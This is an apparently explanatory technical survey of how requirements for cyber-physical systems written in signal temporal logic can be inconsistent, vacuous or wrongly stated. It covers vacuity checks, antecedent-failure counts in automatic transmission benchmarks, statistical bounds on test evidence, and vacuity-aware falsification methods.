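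The jumps turned out to contain an error. Zamponi, Lammel and colleagues (2026), in *STLSAT*, two of whom had worked on the earlier solver, found that it accepts some contradictory formulas, including this one:

$$\mathbf{G}_{[0,5]}\big(x \ge 0 \;\lor\; \mathbf{G}_{[2,2]}(x \ge 0)\big) \;\land\; \mathbf{G}_{[3,5]}(x < 0)$$

At time 3, $x$ is negative, so the first half requires $x \ge 0$ two steps later, at time 5, but the second half requires $x < 0$ at time 5. The earlier solver jumps from 3 to 5, wrongly moves the first obligation to time 7, and so misses the contradiction. Zamponi and colleagues corrected the jumps and checked their proof of the new method with the proof assistant Lean. Their tool runs three solving methods in parallel because none is fastest on every formula.

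### Requirements that conflict with each other

Engineers rarely test a controller against a single requirement, and formulas that are fine on their own can be impossible to satisfy together. Melani and colleagues give an example from a railway system, in which $a$ is an angle and time advances in steps:

$$\mathbf{G}_{[3,50]}\,\mathbf{F}_{[5,20]}(a \ge 80) \qquad\quad \mathbf{G}_{[10,60]}\big(a \ge 80 \rightarrow \mathbf{G}_{[20,40]}(a < 60)\big)$$

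The first formula, evaluated at time 5, requires the angle to reach 80 at some time $s$ between 10 and 25. The second formula then requires it to stay below 60 from $s+20$ to $s+40$. But the first formula, evaluated at $s+15$, requires the angle to reach 80 again between $s+20$ and $s+35$, so no signal can satisfy both formulas.

Every run violates at least one of these formulas. If engineers run a separate campaign for each formula, the counterexamples look like faults in the controller. Engineers will naturally respond by retraining a learned controller, which cannot help because no controller can satisfy all the formulas together.

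A solver can also identify which requirements conflict. Zamponi and colleagues use three requirements for an irrigation controller. From every moment in the first 100 time units, the water flow must reach 50 l/min at some point 10 to 40 units later. Whenever the flow reaches 50 l/min, it must drop below 5 within 10 units and stay below 5 for another 30. The flow must never reach 100 l/min. Their tool proves in under a second that the three are inconsistent and traces the conflict to the first two. A reviewer would be unlikely to notice this conflict by reading, because if the flow had to stay below 5 for 29 units instead of 30, a controller could satisfy all three requirements by watering once every 31 units.

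Requirements can also be consistent even though one prevents another from ever applying. *Vacuous Real-time Requirements*, by Post, Hoenicke and Podelski (2011), gives an example with two requirements. Under the first, if a button stays pressed for more than 5 s, an assistance function may not then stay off for more than 10 s. Under the second, the button never stays pressed for more than 3 s. A system can satisfy both, but only because the first never applies. Similarly, if someone added the requirement that the gap always exceeds 25 m, the braking rule's condition, a gap below 20 m, could never occur in a run that meets the whole specification.

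Post and colleagues looked for this defect in 258 requirements for automotive software at Bosch, divided into ten sets. Engineers had already reviewed every set by hand. The program proved eight sets free of vacuity, ran out of memory on one, and found a real error in the largest, which had 81 requirements. One of these specified what should happen when the accelerator pedal is at 0 and the driver brakes. Another gave the pedal's value as "between 0 and 100", and its formal version excluded both ends of the range, so the pedal could never be at 0. More than 60 other requirements separated the two in the set. Correcting the error took about half an hour.

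In a falsification campaign, the same error could carry over from the formulas to the test inputs. An engineer who took the pedal's range from that requirement would never simulate a driver whose foot is off the accelerator.

The number of requirements was a poor predictor of how much time and memory the program needed. It found the error among the 81 requirements in 6 s but ran out of memory on a set of only ten. Some requirements rule out so many combinations of signals that they make the search smaller.

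Timing rules can also lead a system into a dead end. In *rt-Inconsistency*, Post, Hoenicke and Podelski call a set of requirements rt-inconsistent if a run can reach a point where it has broken none of them but must break one to continue. A small example from the University of Freiburg has two rules about a signal $a$. Once $a$ becomes true, one rule requires it to stay true for less than 5 time units, and the other requires at least 15. The only way to satisfy both is to keep $a$ false forever. If $a$ meant that the controller is braking, the two rules together would forbid it to brake. Freiburg's vacuity check does not flag the pair, because both rules are triggered before the run reaches the dead end.

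Bosch and the University of Freiburg have continued this work. In *Formalization and Analysis of Real-Time Requirements*, Post and Hoenicke evaluated a tool chain at Bosch. Engineers write requirements in fixed English patterns, and software translates them into formulas and checks them for consistency, real-time consistency (rt-consistency) and vacuity. *Incremental methods for checking real-time consistency* (2020) gives algorithms for extending such checks to larger sets of requirements.

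### Faulty formulas that pass every check

A formula can be consistent, non-redundant and non-vacuous and still state the wrong requirement. These programs cannot detect that error because they have no access to what the author meant.

The ViSpec study gives some idea of how often this happens. Hoxha and colleagues had experts grade the participants' formulas from 1 to 5. A 5 meant the formula was completely accurate, a 4 that it was inaccurate but automated debugging tools could help correct it, and a 3 that it was inaccurate but an expert could easily correct it. University participants averaged 4.43 and industry participants averaged 4.76.

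These averages give only a range for the share of inaccurate formulas. If the grades were whole numbers and everyone answered all ten tasks, between 14% and 57% of the university group's formulas were inaccurate. The lower figure assumes that every inaccurate formula got a 1, and the upper figure assumes that each got a 4. For the industry group, the range is 6% to 24%. The three checks rejected 22% of the 87 formulas they covered. If those formulas were typical of the study, the checks may have caught nearly all the inaccurate ones or only about half. There is no way to tell how many of the 68 formulas that passed were accurate.

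The participants who wrote the faulty formulas would probably not have caught the remaining errors themselves. Hoxha and colleagues found no correlation between the time participants spent and the correctness of their answers, and took this as a sign that participants were unaware of their mistakes. The researchers also concluded that the tutorial should further emphasize the difference between "if" and "and".

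Confusing the two can produce a formula with no logical defect at all. In one task, the speed should go over 80 at some point in the first 40 s, and the engine should then stay over 4000 rpm for 30 s. Another task had the same numbers but made the engine's behaviour conditional on the speed going over 80. The correct formula for the conditional task is:

$$\mathbf{G}_{[0,40]}\big(v > 80 \;\rightarrow\; \mathbf{G}_{[0,30]}(\omega > 4000)\big)$$

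This formula is wrong for the unconditional task because a parked car satisfies it. It passes all three checks whether or not the task is unconditional. The transmission formula from the previous section that puts an implication under "eventually" also passes all three.

The solvers also use no model of the system, so they accept any signal as a possible trace, including a speed that jumps from 0 to 200 in an instant. The requirement that speed exceed 100 from the first moment therefore passes the validity check, although no car that starts from rest can meet it. The braking rule also passes, even if the vehicle ahead never comes close enough to trigger it. This fault depends on the trace, so engineers can detect it only after they have simulated the system.

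## Runs that satisfy a requirement without exercising it

Hardware engineers met this problem in the 1990s, when they began to verify chip designs by model checking. A model checker explores every reachable state of a finite model and either proves that the model satisfies a formula or returns a counterexample. A common requirement on a chip is that every request eventually gets an acknowledgement:

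$$\mathbf{G}(\text{req} \rightarrow \mathbf{F}\,\text{ack})$$

A formula about how a chip responds to requests holds for any chip if the model of the chip's surroundings never sends a request. In *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic*, Gurfinkel and Chechik (2010) credit Beatty and Bryant with naming this problem "antecedent failure" in 1994, when they were verifying a microprocessor.

Beer and colleagues at IBM's research laboratory in Haifa reported in 1997 that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. They also reported that a vacuous pass always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the model of the environment. The 20% is the best-known figure for how often vacuous passes occur, but it comes from one laboratory's experience and applies to first runs, before anyone has debugged the model.

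Vacuity probably doesn't always indicate a problem. In *Vacuity in practice*, Ben-David, Copty and colleagues (2015) cite studies in which engineers did not regard every vacuity their tools found as a problem. They also complain that some definitions of vacuity need such slow algorithms that users may wait a long time for results they don't care about.

### Replacing part of a formula

Most model checkers return nothing to inspect when a formula holds, as Kupferman and Vardi (2003) point out in *Vacuity Detection in Temporal Model Checking*. Beer and colleagues gave users a way to question such a result. The notation $\varphi[\psi \leftarrow x]$ means the formula $\varphi$ with its subformula $\psi$ replaced by $x$. In a given system, $\psi$ does not affect $\varphi$ if the system satisfies $\varphi[\psi \leftarrow x]$ for every possible $x$. A system satisfies $\varphi$ vacuously if it satisfies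 $\varphi$ and at least one subformula does not affect $\varphi$ in that system.

There are infinitely many replacements, but for a subformula that occurs once, a program has to try only the hardest. If the subformula stands under an even number of negations, its polarity is positive, and "false" is the hardest replacement. Under an odd number, its polarity is negative and the hardest replacement is "true". A system that passes with the hardest replacement passes with all the others. For the request formula, written as $\mathbf{G}(\neg\text{req} \lor \mathbf{F}\,\text{ack})$, this gives two stricter formulas:

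| Part replaced | Polarity | Replacement | Stricter formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| req | negative | true | $\mathbf{G}\,\mathbf{F}\,\text{ack}$ |
| ack | positive | false | $\mathbf{G}\,\neg\text{req}$ |

A system that satisfies either of these properties passes the original requirement vacuously. The first row describes a system that keeps sending acknowledgements whether or not anyone has requested one. The second row is antecedent failure. *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae* (Purandare and Somenzi, 2002) describes vacuity detection in general as a search for properties that could be made stricter and still hold.

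The braking rule can pass vacuously in both ways. A controller passes by antecedent failure if the gap never falls below 20 m. A controller that holds the brake fully on from the start passes vacuously even if the gap does fall below 20 m, because it also satisfies the stricter formula "always brake within 1 s".

The definition needs more care when a subformula occurs twice. For example, $\mathbf{G}(p \rightarrow \mathbf{X}\,p)$, where $\mathbf{X}$ means "at the next step", requires $p$ to stay true once it is true. In a model with a single state that repeats forever, no formula changes its truth value, so the requirement still holds when any other formula replaces both occurrences of $p$. If the model gains a clock signal that is unrelated to $p$ and alternates between true and false, replacing $p$ with the clock makes the formula fail. Adding the clock therefore changes the original formula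 from vacuous to non-vacuous, even though the behavior of $p$ is the same.

Armoni and colleagues removed this dependence in 2003 by allowing the replacement to be any signal, including signals that the model doesn't contain. Gurfinkel and Chechik extended the idea to branching-time logics. Their definition agrees with Armoni's for LTL, whose formulas describe one run at a time, so the extension matters little for work on simulated traces.

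### From proofs to tests

A model checker covers every run of the model, but a test campaign covers only some of them. *Vacuity in Testing* (Ball and Kupferman, 2008) therefore distinguishes two kinds of vacuous pass. A pass is strongly vacuous if some part of the specification makes no difference in any run the system can produce, and weakly vacuous if that part makes no difference in the runs tested. Weak vacuity may mean only that more tests are needed. Strong vacuity is a reason to re-examine the system and the specification, because something the requirement's writer expected to happen cannot happen.

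Simulation alone can establish only weak vacuity. If the gap stays above 20 m throughout a campaign, the simulated traffic may have been too gentle, or something in the model may prevent the vehicles from getting that close. More runs can rule out the second explanation by producing a close approach, but they can't confirm it.

Ball and Kupferman give an example in which checking for vacuity leads to a bug that ordinary coverage misses. A small circuit must acknowledge each request immediately or within the next two steps. Three test sequences take the circuit through every one of its transitions, and all three pass. But the circuit sends an acknowledgement only when another request is arriving, so a single request followed by silence never gets one.

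These tests are complete by the usual measure of coverage, but they leave some transitions unused in the monitor, an automaton that tracks the specification. One of these transitions occurs when an acknowledgement arrives at the last permitted step without a new request. A tester trying to trigger it will naturally send a single request and wait, which exposes the bug.

Checking a set of tests for vacuity takes polynomial time if the program replaces one occurrence at a time, since it only has to check the same finished runs against a few stricter formulas. When the program must replace several occurrences together with an arbitrary signal, Ball and Kupferman guarantee only that the memory needed grows polynomially, so the check could take exponential time.

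### Antecedent failure in a signal

Falsification tools work with real-valued signals and time windows in seconds. Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos (2016), in *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, the extended version of their debugging paper, adapt the test for antecedent failure to such traces. Their check applies to request-response formulas, which may contain several implications as long as none stands under a negation. It has four steps:

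1. For each antecedent $A$, compute its effective interval, the period in which its truth can affect the truth of the whole formula.
2. Build the antecedent-failure mutation $\mathbf{G}_I\,\neg A$, where $I$ is the effective interval. It states that $A$ never happens when it could matter.
3. Run an ordinary monitor to see whether the trace satisfies each mutation.
4. List every implication whose mutation the trace satisfies. If the list is empty, the check counts the trace as non-vacuous.

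For the braking rule, the antecedent is "gap below 20 m" and its effective interval is [0,30], so the mutation is:

$$\mathbf{G}_{[0,30]}\,(\text{gap} \ge 20)$$

The mutation separates two runs that both had a robustness of 0.3. In the first, the car got no closer than 20.3 m and never braked. In the second, it braked to 0.8 at a gap of 15 m. The first run satisfies the mutation and is vacuous, while the second violates it.

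The program must work from the original formula, because rewriting $A \rightarrow B$ as "not $A$, or $B$" removes the arrow that identifies $A$ as the antecedent. The check is fast, and its running time depends on the number of implications, the size of the formula and the length of the trace.

The effective interval matters because simulations often run longer than the formula's outer window. If the braking simulation lasts 35 s and the gap first falls below 20 m at 33 s, the rule no longer applies at that point. Checking the whole trace would wrongly count this run as a test of the controller, while checking only [0,30] shows that it is vacuous.

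To find the effective intervals, the program starts at the top of the formula with [0,0], because the verdict on a trace is the formula's truth at time zero. "Not", "and", "or" and implication pass the interval down unchanged. "Always" and "eventually" add their own windows to it, lower end to lower end and upper end to upper end:

$$[l,u] \oplus [l',u'] = [\,l+l',\; u+u'\,]$$

Nested rules show how the windows add up. With the intervals from an example by Dokhanchi and colleagues, take:

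$$\mathbf{G}_{[1,2]}\Big(\mathbf{F}_{[3,5]}\,b \;\rightarrow\; \mathbf{G}_{[4,6]}\,(c \rightarrow d)\Big)$$

| Part of the formula | Calculation | Effective interval |
|---|---|---|
| The whole formula | starting value | [0,0] |
| The outer implication and its antecedent, $\mathbf{F}_{[3,5]}\,b$ | [0,0] ⊕ [1,2] | [1,2] |
| The inner implication and its antecedent, $c$ | [1,2] ⊕ [4,6] | [5,8] |

The two mutations are $\mathbf{G}_{[1,2]}\,\neg\mathbf{F}_{[3,5]}\,b$ and $\mathbf{G}_{[5,8]}\,\neg c$. If $c$ is true at 3 s or 9 s but never between 5 and 8 s, the trace satisfies the second mutation, so the program reports that the trace did not exercise the inner rule.

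A trace that satisfies a mutation is vacuous, since the consequent could have been anything. But the check can miss vacuous traces when rules are nested, because it computes the inner interval without accounting for when the outer antecedent held. Suppose $b$ is true only from 3.9 to 4.1 s. The outer antecedent then holds only from 1 to 1.1 s, so the inner rule applies only from 5 to 7.1 s. If $c$ is true only around 7.5 s, it falls within [5,8] but after the inner rule has stopped applying. The trace violates both mutations, so the check passes it as non-vacuous, even though the value of $d$ had no effect on the result.

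### Deleting one literal at a time

Dokhanchi and colleagues also considered testing whether a single trace still satisfies a formula after it is mutated. The mutation is the same as in their check for inherent vacuity, which rewrites every implication as an "or" and replaces one comparison at a time with "false". If the trace satisfies the mutated formula, that comparison did not have to be true for the trace to satisfy the original.

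This makes a poor alarm for many formulas. One of the transmission requirements is that if the engine speed $\omega$ stays at or below 4500 rpm for 30 s, the vehicle speed $v$ must not exceed 85 in the first 10 s. Without the arrow, it reads:

$$\mathbf{F}_{[0,30]}(\omega > 4500) \;\lor\; \mathbf{G}_{[0,10]}(v \le 85)$$

In a run where the engine peaks at 4000 rpm and the car reaches 60, the antecedent holds and the car obeys the rule, so the run is a proper test of the requirement. Yet the trace still satisfies the formula if the program deletes $\omega > 4500$, because the right half is true. In a run where the engine reaches 5000 rpm, the left half is true and the program can delete the right. Every run that satisfies the formula makes at least one half true, so the deletion test flags all of them. The same happens when an "or" stands under "eventually", because one half being true at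 one moment is enough to satisfy the formula.

Dokhanchi and colleagues state this too broadly, as a theorem about every formula that contains an "or" after the rewriting. They prove it by picking a moment when the "or" is true and deleting a comparison that isn't needed at that moment. But under "always", one half of the "or" may be needed at some moments and the other half at others.

The braking rule requires the controller to brake within one second whenever the gap is below 20 m. Suppose that the gap is 26 m for the first 10 s and the controller doesn't brake, and that the gap then drops to 15 m and the controller immediately brakes to 0.8 and keeps braking. This run satisfies the rule, but would violate it if either comparison were removed. Without the comparison on the gap, the rule would require braking within the first second, and without the comparison on the brake, it would require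 a gap of at least 20 m throughout. The test therefore correctly does not flag the run.

The test's usefulness depends on the formula. If the formula has an "or" with no "always" above it, the test flags every satisfying trace. If it has no "or" at all, deleting any comparison leaves a formula that no trace can satisfy, so the test never flags a trace. In both cases engineers know the result before running a simulation. For an ordinary request-response formula, the result depends on the trace, but a flag can mean either that the request never occurred or that the response held throughout.

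One definition in the extended paper counts the flagged traces as vacuous, but a later one calls them "partially covering". The paper also suggests using the mutation to show which half of an "or" made a formula true, so that the search can target that half. The opposite mutation helps explain a counterexample. If a trace violates $\mathbf{F}(a \land \mathbf{F}\,b)$ but satisfies it once "true" replaces $a$, then $a$ was the obstacle. If $a$ and $b$ both occur but $b$ comes first, replacing either one is enough, and the fault lies in their order.

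### Counting vacuous runs of the automatic transmission

Dokhanchi and colleagues applied the antecedent check to the automatic transmission model. They used S-TaLiRo, a Matlab toolbox that searches for violations by stochastic optimization, and simulated 30 s of driving at a time. They kept all the traces and counted how many satisfied each formula's antecedent-failure mutation.

| Requirement | What happens in a vacuous run | Vacuous runs | Other runs |
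|---|---|---|---|
| No shift from second gear to first and back within 2.5 s | No shift from second to first in the first 27.5 s | 1989 of 2000 | 11 |
| After a shift into first gear, no shift out of it within 2.5 s | No shift into first in the first 27.5 s | 1994 of 2000 | 6 |
| If the engine stays at or below 4500 rpm, the speed stays at or below 85 for 10 s | The engine exceeds 4500 rpm at some point | 97 of 307 | 210 |
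| Within 10 s the speed exceeds 80, and from then on the engine stays below 4500 rpm | The speed stays below 80 for the first 10 s | 1996 of 2000 | 4 |

For the two gear rules, more than 99% of the simulations satisfied the rule without exercising it. The car starts from rest, so to exercise either rule it has to speed up enough to leave first gear and then slow down enough to return to it. Scores based on the gear stay flat, so they give the optimizer little guidance.

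Runs for the engine rule met the antecedent much more often, about two-thirds of the time. Gentle driving is enough to meet it, and engine speed varies continuously, so the score falls as the peak approaches 4500 rpm from above. This probably explains much of the difference, although Dokhanchi and colleagues don't analyse it. They also don't explain why this campaign had only 307 runs, but a search that stops when it finds a violation would produce a number like that.

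A shift from second gear to first is also a shift into first, so any run that triggers the first rule also triggers the second. Yet fewer runs triggered the second rule, so the two counts must come from different sets of traces. Counts as small as 11 and 6 can easily differ by chance.

The last row needs an explanation because an earlier version of the paper printed the antecedent as $v \le 80$. A vacuous run would then have had to exceed 80 throughout the first 10 s, including at time zero, which is impossible for a car that starts from rest. The extended version corrects the antecedent to $v \ge 80$:

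$$\mathbf{F}_{[0,10]}\big(v \ge 80 \;\rightarrow\; \mathbf{G}_{[0,30]}(\omega \le 4500)\big)$$

The count now makes sense, because it means only four runs reached 80 within 10 s. But the formula still has an implication under "eventually" where the English requirement needs an "and", and this mistake is more serious with the comparison reversed. Any run that starts from rest has zero speed at time zero, so the antecedent is false at that moment and the implication is true. This satisfies the whole formula, whatever the engine does.

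All 2000 runs were therefore vacuous in the general sense, including the four that the check did not flag. The check flags runs in which the antecedent never occurs, which is the right test under "always" but not under "eventually".

Dokhanchi and colleagues suggest that engineers use the counts to choose better starting points for the search, so that the antecedent holds from the beginning.

### What eleven exercised runs are worth

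The counts make it possible to calculate how much evidence a campaign without violations would provide. Suppose a tester draws the inputs for 2000 runs independently at random, 11 runs trigger the first gear rule, and no run violates it. This case is hypothetical because Dokhanchi and colleagues don't report how many runs violated each formula, and with the window they printed, any run that triggers the rule violates it. The calculation therefore assumes the original benchmark's window, which excludes the present moment.

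If each run has a probability $p$ of violating the rule, the chance that $n$ runs all pass is $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$p_{95} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For large $n$ this is roughly $3/n$. The result depends heavily on which runs the tester counts:

| Runs counted | $n$ | 95% upper bound on the violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| All runs | 2000 | 0.15% per run |
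| Runs that triggered the first gear rule | 11 | 24% per triggering run |
| Runs that triggered the second gear rule, if only 6 did | 6 | 39% per triggering run |

Both bounds for the first rule are correct, but they apply to different rates. The 0.15% bounds how often runs like those in the test violate the rule, and it is low mainly because only about 0.55% of such runs trigger the rule. Multiplying 0.55% by 24% gives 0.13%, close to the bound for all runs. The 24% bounds how often the controller violates the rule when it applies, which is usually what the engineers wanted to know.

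A controller can be quite bad and still pass. If it mishandles one trigger in ten, it has a 31% chance ($0.9^{11}$) of getting through 11 independent triggers without a violation. If it mishandles one in two, the chance is about 1 in 2000.

The difference matters most when the system will face conditions unlike those in the tests. Suppose the learned braking controller has the same record of 2000 clean runs, 11 of which brought the gap below 20 m. In dense city traffic, the gap might fall below 20 m in nearly every half-minute. The 0.15% bound would then no longer apply, and the test record would be compatible with a violation in up to 24% of such half-minutes. Even that figure assumes that close approaches in the city resemble those in the simulations.

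Improving the bound with more runs of the same kind takes many simulations. To get it below 5% per triggering run, the tester needs 59 triggering runs without a violation, and to get it below 1%, 299. If 11 in 2000 runs trigger the rule, that means about 10,700 and 54,000 simulations, respectively. Searching for inputs that trigger the rule usually takes fewer.

Neither bound applies to a campaign run by an optimizer. S-TaLiRo chooses new inputs based on earlier scores, so its runs are not independent draws from a fixed distribution. Eleven triggering runs might be small variations on a single manoeuvre and reveal little more than one run would. But the optimizer searches for violations, so its failure to find one may be stronger evidence than the same number of random runs without a violation. The formula above does not show which effect is larger. Engineers who want a defensible bound can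 reserve part of the simulation budget for independent random inputs and apply the formula to the runs among them that trigger the rule.

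## Measuring vacuity and searching for inputs that exercise the requirement

In the transmission campaigns, almost none of the optimizer's simulations triggered the gear rules. Engineers can waste fewer simulations by giving the optimizer a better score or by making it trigger a rule before it tries to break that rule.

The case for a better score comes from Ferrère, Nickovic and colleagues (2019), in *Interface-Aware Signal Temporal Logic*. In their example, a system must grant every request within 2 time units. A request occurs when the signal req is at least 4, and a grant when the signal gnt is at least 4:

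$$\mathbf{G}\big(\text{req} \ge 4 \;\rightarrow\; \mathbf{F}_{[0,2]}\,(\text{gnt} \ge 4)\big)$$

In one run, req rises to 5 at each request, which is 1 above its threshold, while gnt never gets above 1, which is 3 below its threshold. Ordinary robustness at a request is the larger of $4-5$ and $1-4$, so the run scores −1 rather than −3. This score reflects the smallest change that would make the trace satisfy the requirement, which is to lower req by 1 at each request so that the requests no longer count. The score therefore depends on the tester's input and would be the same if gnt had stayed at 0.

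### Output robustness and input vacuity

Interface-aware STL adds a declaration to the formula. A specification becomes a triple $(X, Y, \varphi)$, where $X$ is the set of input signals, $Y$ the set of output signals and $\varphi$ an ordinary STL formula. Ferrère and colleagues then define two scores, output robustness $\mu$ and input vacuity $\nu$. Both combine values with the same minimums and maximums as ordinary robustness, but they start from different values for the individual comparisons:

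| Signals in the comparison | Value for output robustness | Value for input vacuity |
|---|---|---|
| Only inputs | +∞ if true, −∞ if false | the ordinary margin |
| At least one output | the ordinary margin | 0 |

Output robustness measures how far the outputs are from changing the verdict, with the input taken as given. Input vacuity measures how firmly the input alone settles the verdict, with the outputs treated as unknown. Signals that are neither inputs nor outputs, such as internal states, count as given for output robustness and as unknown for input vacuity.

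At a request in the run above, output robustness is $\max(-\infty, -3) = -3$, which measures the size of the system's failure. Input vacuity is $\max(-1, 0) = 0$, so the input did not determine the verdict.

In a second run, req never rises above 2. Output robustness is +∞, because no change to gnt could violate the formula. Input vacuity is $\max(4-2, 0) = 2$, so req would have to rise by at least 2 before the system had anything to respond to. With $k$ standing for any number from 0 upwards, the possible combinations are:

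| Output robustness | Input vacuity | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| +∞ | $+k$ | vacuously true |
| $+k$ | 0 | non-vacuously true |
| $-k$ | 0 | non-vacuously false |
| −∞ | $-k$ | vacuously false |

A run is vacuously false if the input alone violates the formula. This could happen if the formula also required the tester's req signal to stay below 10. It can't happen with a plain request-response formula whose antecedent involves only inputs and whose consequent involves only outputs, because the input vacuity of such a formula is never negative. If both scores are 0, the run lies on the boundary and could be true or false.

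Ferrère and colleagues prove that if input vacuity is positive, the formula holds for that input whatever the outputs are. An input vacuity of 0 is weaker evidence than the table suggests. If the consequent is always true, such as "gnt is at least 4 or below 4", every run with a request has an input vacuity of 0 and counts as non-vacuously true, although no output could have violated the formula. The logical checks that engineers run before simulation would catch this mistake.

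The two scores also separate the braking runs that ordinary robustness confused. With the gap declared as an input and the brake signal as an output, they are:

| Run | Ordinary robustness | Output robustness | Input vacuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap never below 26 m, no braking | 6 | +∞ | 6 |
| Gap never below 20.3 m, no braking | 0.3 | +∞ | 0.3 |
| Gap falls to 15 m, brake reaches 0.8 in time | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

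### An engine and a fuel cell

Ferrère and colleagues added the scores to Breach, a falsification toolbox for Matlab, and tried them on a model of an engine's fuel control. The inputs are the accelerator pedal angle and the engine speed, and the output is the air-to-fuel ratio. Whenever the pedal angle rises by more than 10 degrees within 0.1 s, the ratio must stay within 1% of 14.7 for the next 2 s.

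In one run, the pedal stepped from 0 to 9.95 degrees and the ratio peaked at 14.767. Ordinary robustness was 0.08, which is how much further the ratio could have risen before leaving the permitted band. But the step was too small to trigger the rule, so output robustness was infinite. Input vacuity was 0.05 because the step was 0.05 degrees too small.

Ferrère and colleagues then ran two searches of up to 100 simulations each, one guided by ordinary robustness and the other by output robustness. Both started from a step of 10.1 degrees, which triggers the rule. With the pedal angle in degrees, the searches behaved identically and found the same violation. They then expressed the angle in revolutions, which changed the threshold from 10 degrees to 0.028 revolutions but didn't change the meaning of the formula. In the search guided by ordinary robustness, all 100 simulations scored 0.028 and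 none violated the requirement. The search guided by output robustness found a violation after 88 simulations.

The moments when the pedal is steady cause this. At those moments the antecedent is false by the full threshold, so they score at least 10 when the angle is in degrees, which is far too high to be the minimum over the run. When the angle is in revolutions, they can score as little as 0.028, and this becomes the score of the whole run. The optimizer can then make the step larger or smaller without changing the score.

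The other model was a proprietary controller for the air supply of a hydrogen fuel cell, with almost 4,000 blocks and 400 states. One of its 23 requirements was that a response signal must stay at or above a reference whenever a flag is on. The flag dominated ordinary robustness, so every run scored either 0.5 or −0.5. Output robustness varied with the response, so the engineers could use it to locate the moment in a failed run when the response was furthest below the reference. Diagnosis based on ordinary robustness had pointed to the flag. Ferrère and colleagues also used each score to search for a violation, from a fixed input and over three controller parameters, but neither search found one.

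Output robustness removes the effect of units only when an input's margin is compared with an output's. Suppose a car must stay below 120 km/h and its engine below 4750 rpm, and a run peaks at 100 km/h and 4700 rpm. The margins are 20 and 50, so the score is 20, the speed margin, although the engine is within about 1% of its limit and the car is 17% below its own. Both signals are outputs, so output robustness is also 20. Ferrère and colleagues treat units as a separate problem, though their definitions also allow a tester to score one signal at a time.

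The way an engineer writes a formula can change the score as well. Eddeland, Smallbone and colleagues (2020), in *Enhancing Temporal Logic Falsification with Specification Transformation and Valued Booleans*, translate requirements that engineers draw as block diagrams into STL. They point out that a switch between two conditions has two logically equivalent translations with different robustness. One of their requirements limits the speed to 50 in third gear or lower and to 200 otherwise. With $g$ for the gear, the translations are:

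$$(g \le 3 \land v < 50) \lor (g > 3 \land v < 200) \qquad (g \le 3 \rightarrow v < 50) \land (g > 3 \rightarrow v < 200)$$

In second gear at a speed of 40, the left version scores 1, which is the distance from gear 2 to gear 3, and the right version scores 10, which is the margin on the speed. If the tester chose the gear as an input, both versions would have an output robustness of 10. In an automatic transmission the gear is an output, so the scores still differ.

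### Triggering the rule first

Even with a better score, the optimizer must still find an input that triggers the rule. Output robustness is infinite on every vacuous run, so it gives no direction until an input triggers the rule. Input vacuity could guide the search until then, since it falls as the input gets closer to triggering the rule.

In *Vacuity aware falsification for MTL request-response specifications* (2017), Dokhanchi, Yaghoubi and colleagues split the search into two stages:

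1. Search for a prefix, the opening part of the input, that makes the antecedent true. This is a falsification problem of its own, because a run that triggers the rule violates the antecedent-failure mutation.
2. Search for a suffix, the rest of the input, that makes the consequent fail.

The split works because a controller cannot react to inputs it hasn't received yet. For the braking controller, a prefix might slow the vehicle ahead until the gap drops below 20 m at 12 s. In a deterministic simulation, the gap drops below 20 m at 12 s in every run with that prefix, whatever the vehicle ahead does later. Every simulation in the second stage can therefore exercise the rule.

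A fixed prefix also fixes the state of the car at the trigger. If the controller mishandles only fast approaches and the first stage has found a slow one, no suffix will expose the fault in that first response. The controller has only 1 s to brake under this rule, so a suffix has little time to affect the response. The second stage is more useful when the consequent covers a long period.

In 2016, Takumi Akazaki proposed a statistical method that, as Ferrère and colleagues describe it, uses Gaussian process regression to estimate where in the input space the antecedent is likely to hold. A Gaussian process predicts a quantity at untried inputs from its values at tried ones, and gives an uncertainty for each prediction. If it predicts that the antecedent's robustness at some input is 2, with a standard deviation of 2, the chance that the antecedent holds there is about 84%. If it predicts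 −1 with the same standard deviation, the chance is about 31%. The search can then favour inputs where the chance is high. The estimate is most useful when the antecedent depends on the system's behaviour, because a tool can check without running a simulation whether an antecedent about inputs alone holds.

When a rule's antecedent is about inputs, testers can build an input generator that always triggers the rule. Prabhu and Savaliya, in *Towards Efficient Input Space Exploration for Falsification of Input Signal Class Augmented STL*, did this for a fuel-control rule about sudden pedal movements, in which the pedal angle has to go from below 8.8 degrees to above 40 within 0.05 s. An ordinary generator with control points every 2 s and straight lines between them can't produce such a step. The pedal's range is 61.2 degrees, so even the steepest line takes about a second to get from 8.8 to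 40 degrees. Control points every 0.05 s would allow the step, but a 50 s run would then need about 1,000 of them for each input.

Their generator forms the step from four control points. The angle stays low for 0.5 s, rises within 0.05 s and stays high for another 0.5 s. The optimizer chooses the time of the step, its low and high levels, and the pedal input around that time. Since the trigger time is known, the tool can drop the antecedent from the formula and score only the consequent over the right period. The formula therefore changes from run to run.

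This also fixed a flaw in the antecedent. A spike that goes from low to high and back within 0.05 s satisfies the usual STL formula for a sudden rise. The engineers did not have that kind of pedal movement in mind, and the generator cannot produce it.

### Results on the air-fuel benchmark

The best test of antecedent-first search comes from Dokhanchi, Yaghoubi and colleagues (2017), in *ARCH-COMP17 Category Report*. They used the same fuel-control model and required the air-to-fuel ratio to stay within 0.8% of its reference from 1 to 5 s after each sudden throttle change in either direction. They had tightened this tolerance to make violations possible. They ran each method 50 times, with 100 simulations per attempt. For vacuity-aware falsification, S-TaLiRo tried to trigger the rule in the first half of the run.

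| Search | Violation found by random sampling | Violation found by simulated annealing |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary falsification | 7 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
| Vacuity-aware falsification | 9 of 50 | 29 of 50 |
| Single pulses that always trigger the rule | not tried | 4 of 50 |

Chance could easily explain the difference between 7 and 9, but not the one between 9 and 29. Successful attempts also needed fewer simulations with annealing, an average of 39 instead of 50.

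The pulses triggered the rule in every simulation and still did worse than ordinary annealing. Dokhanchi and colleagues conclude that the hard part of this benchmark is violating the consequent. The pulse experiment alone does not prove this, because it also limited the throttle to one pulse per run, and violations may depend on throttle changes before the pulse.

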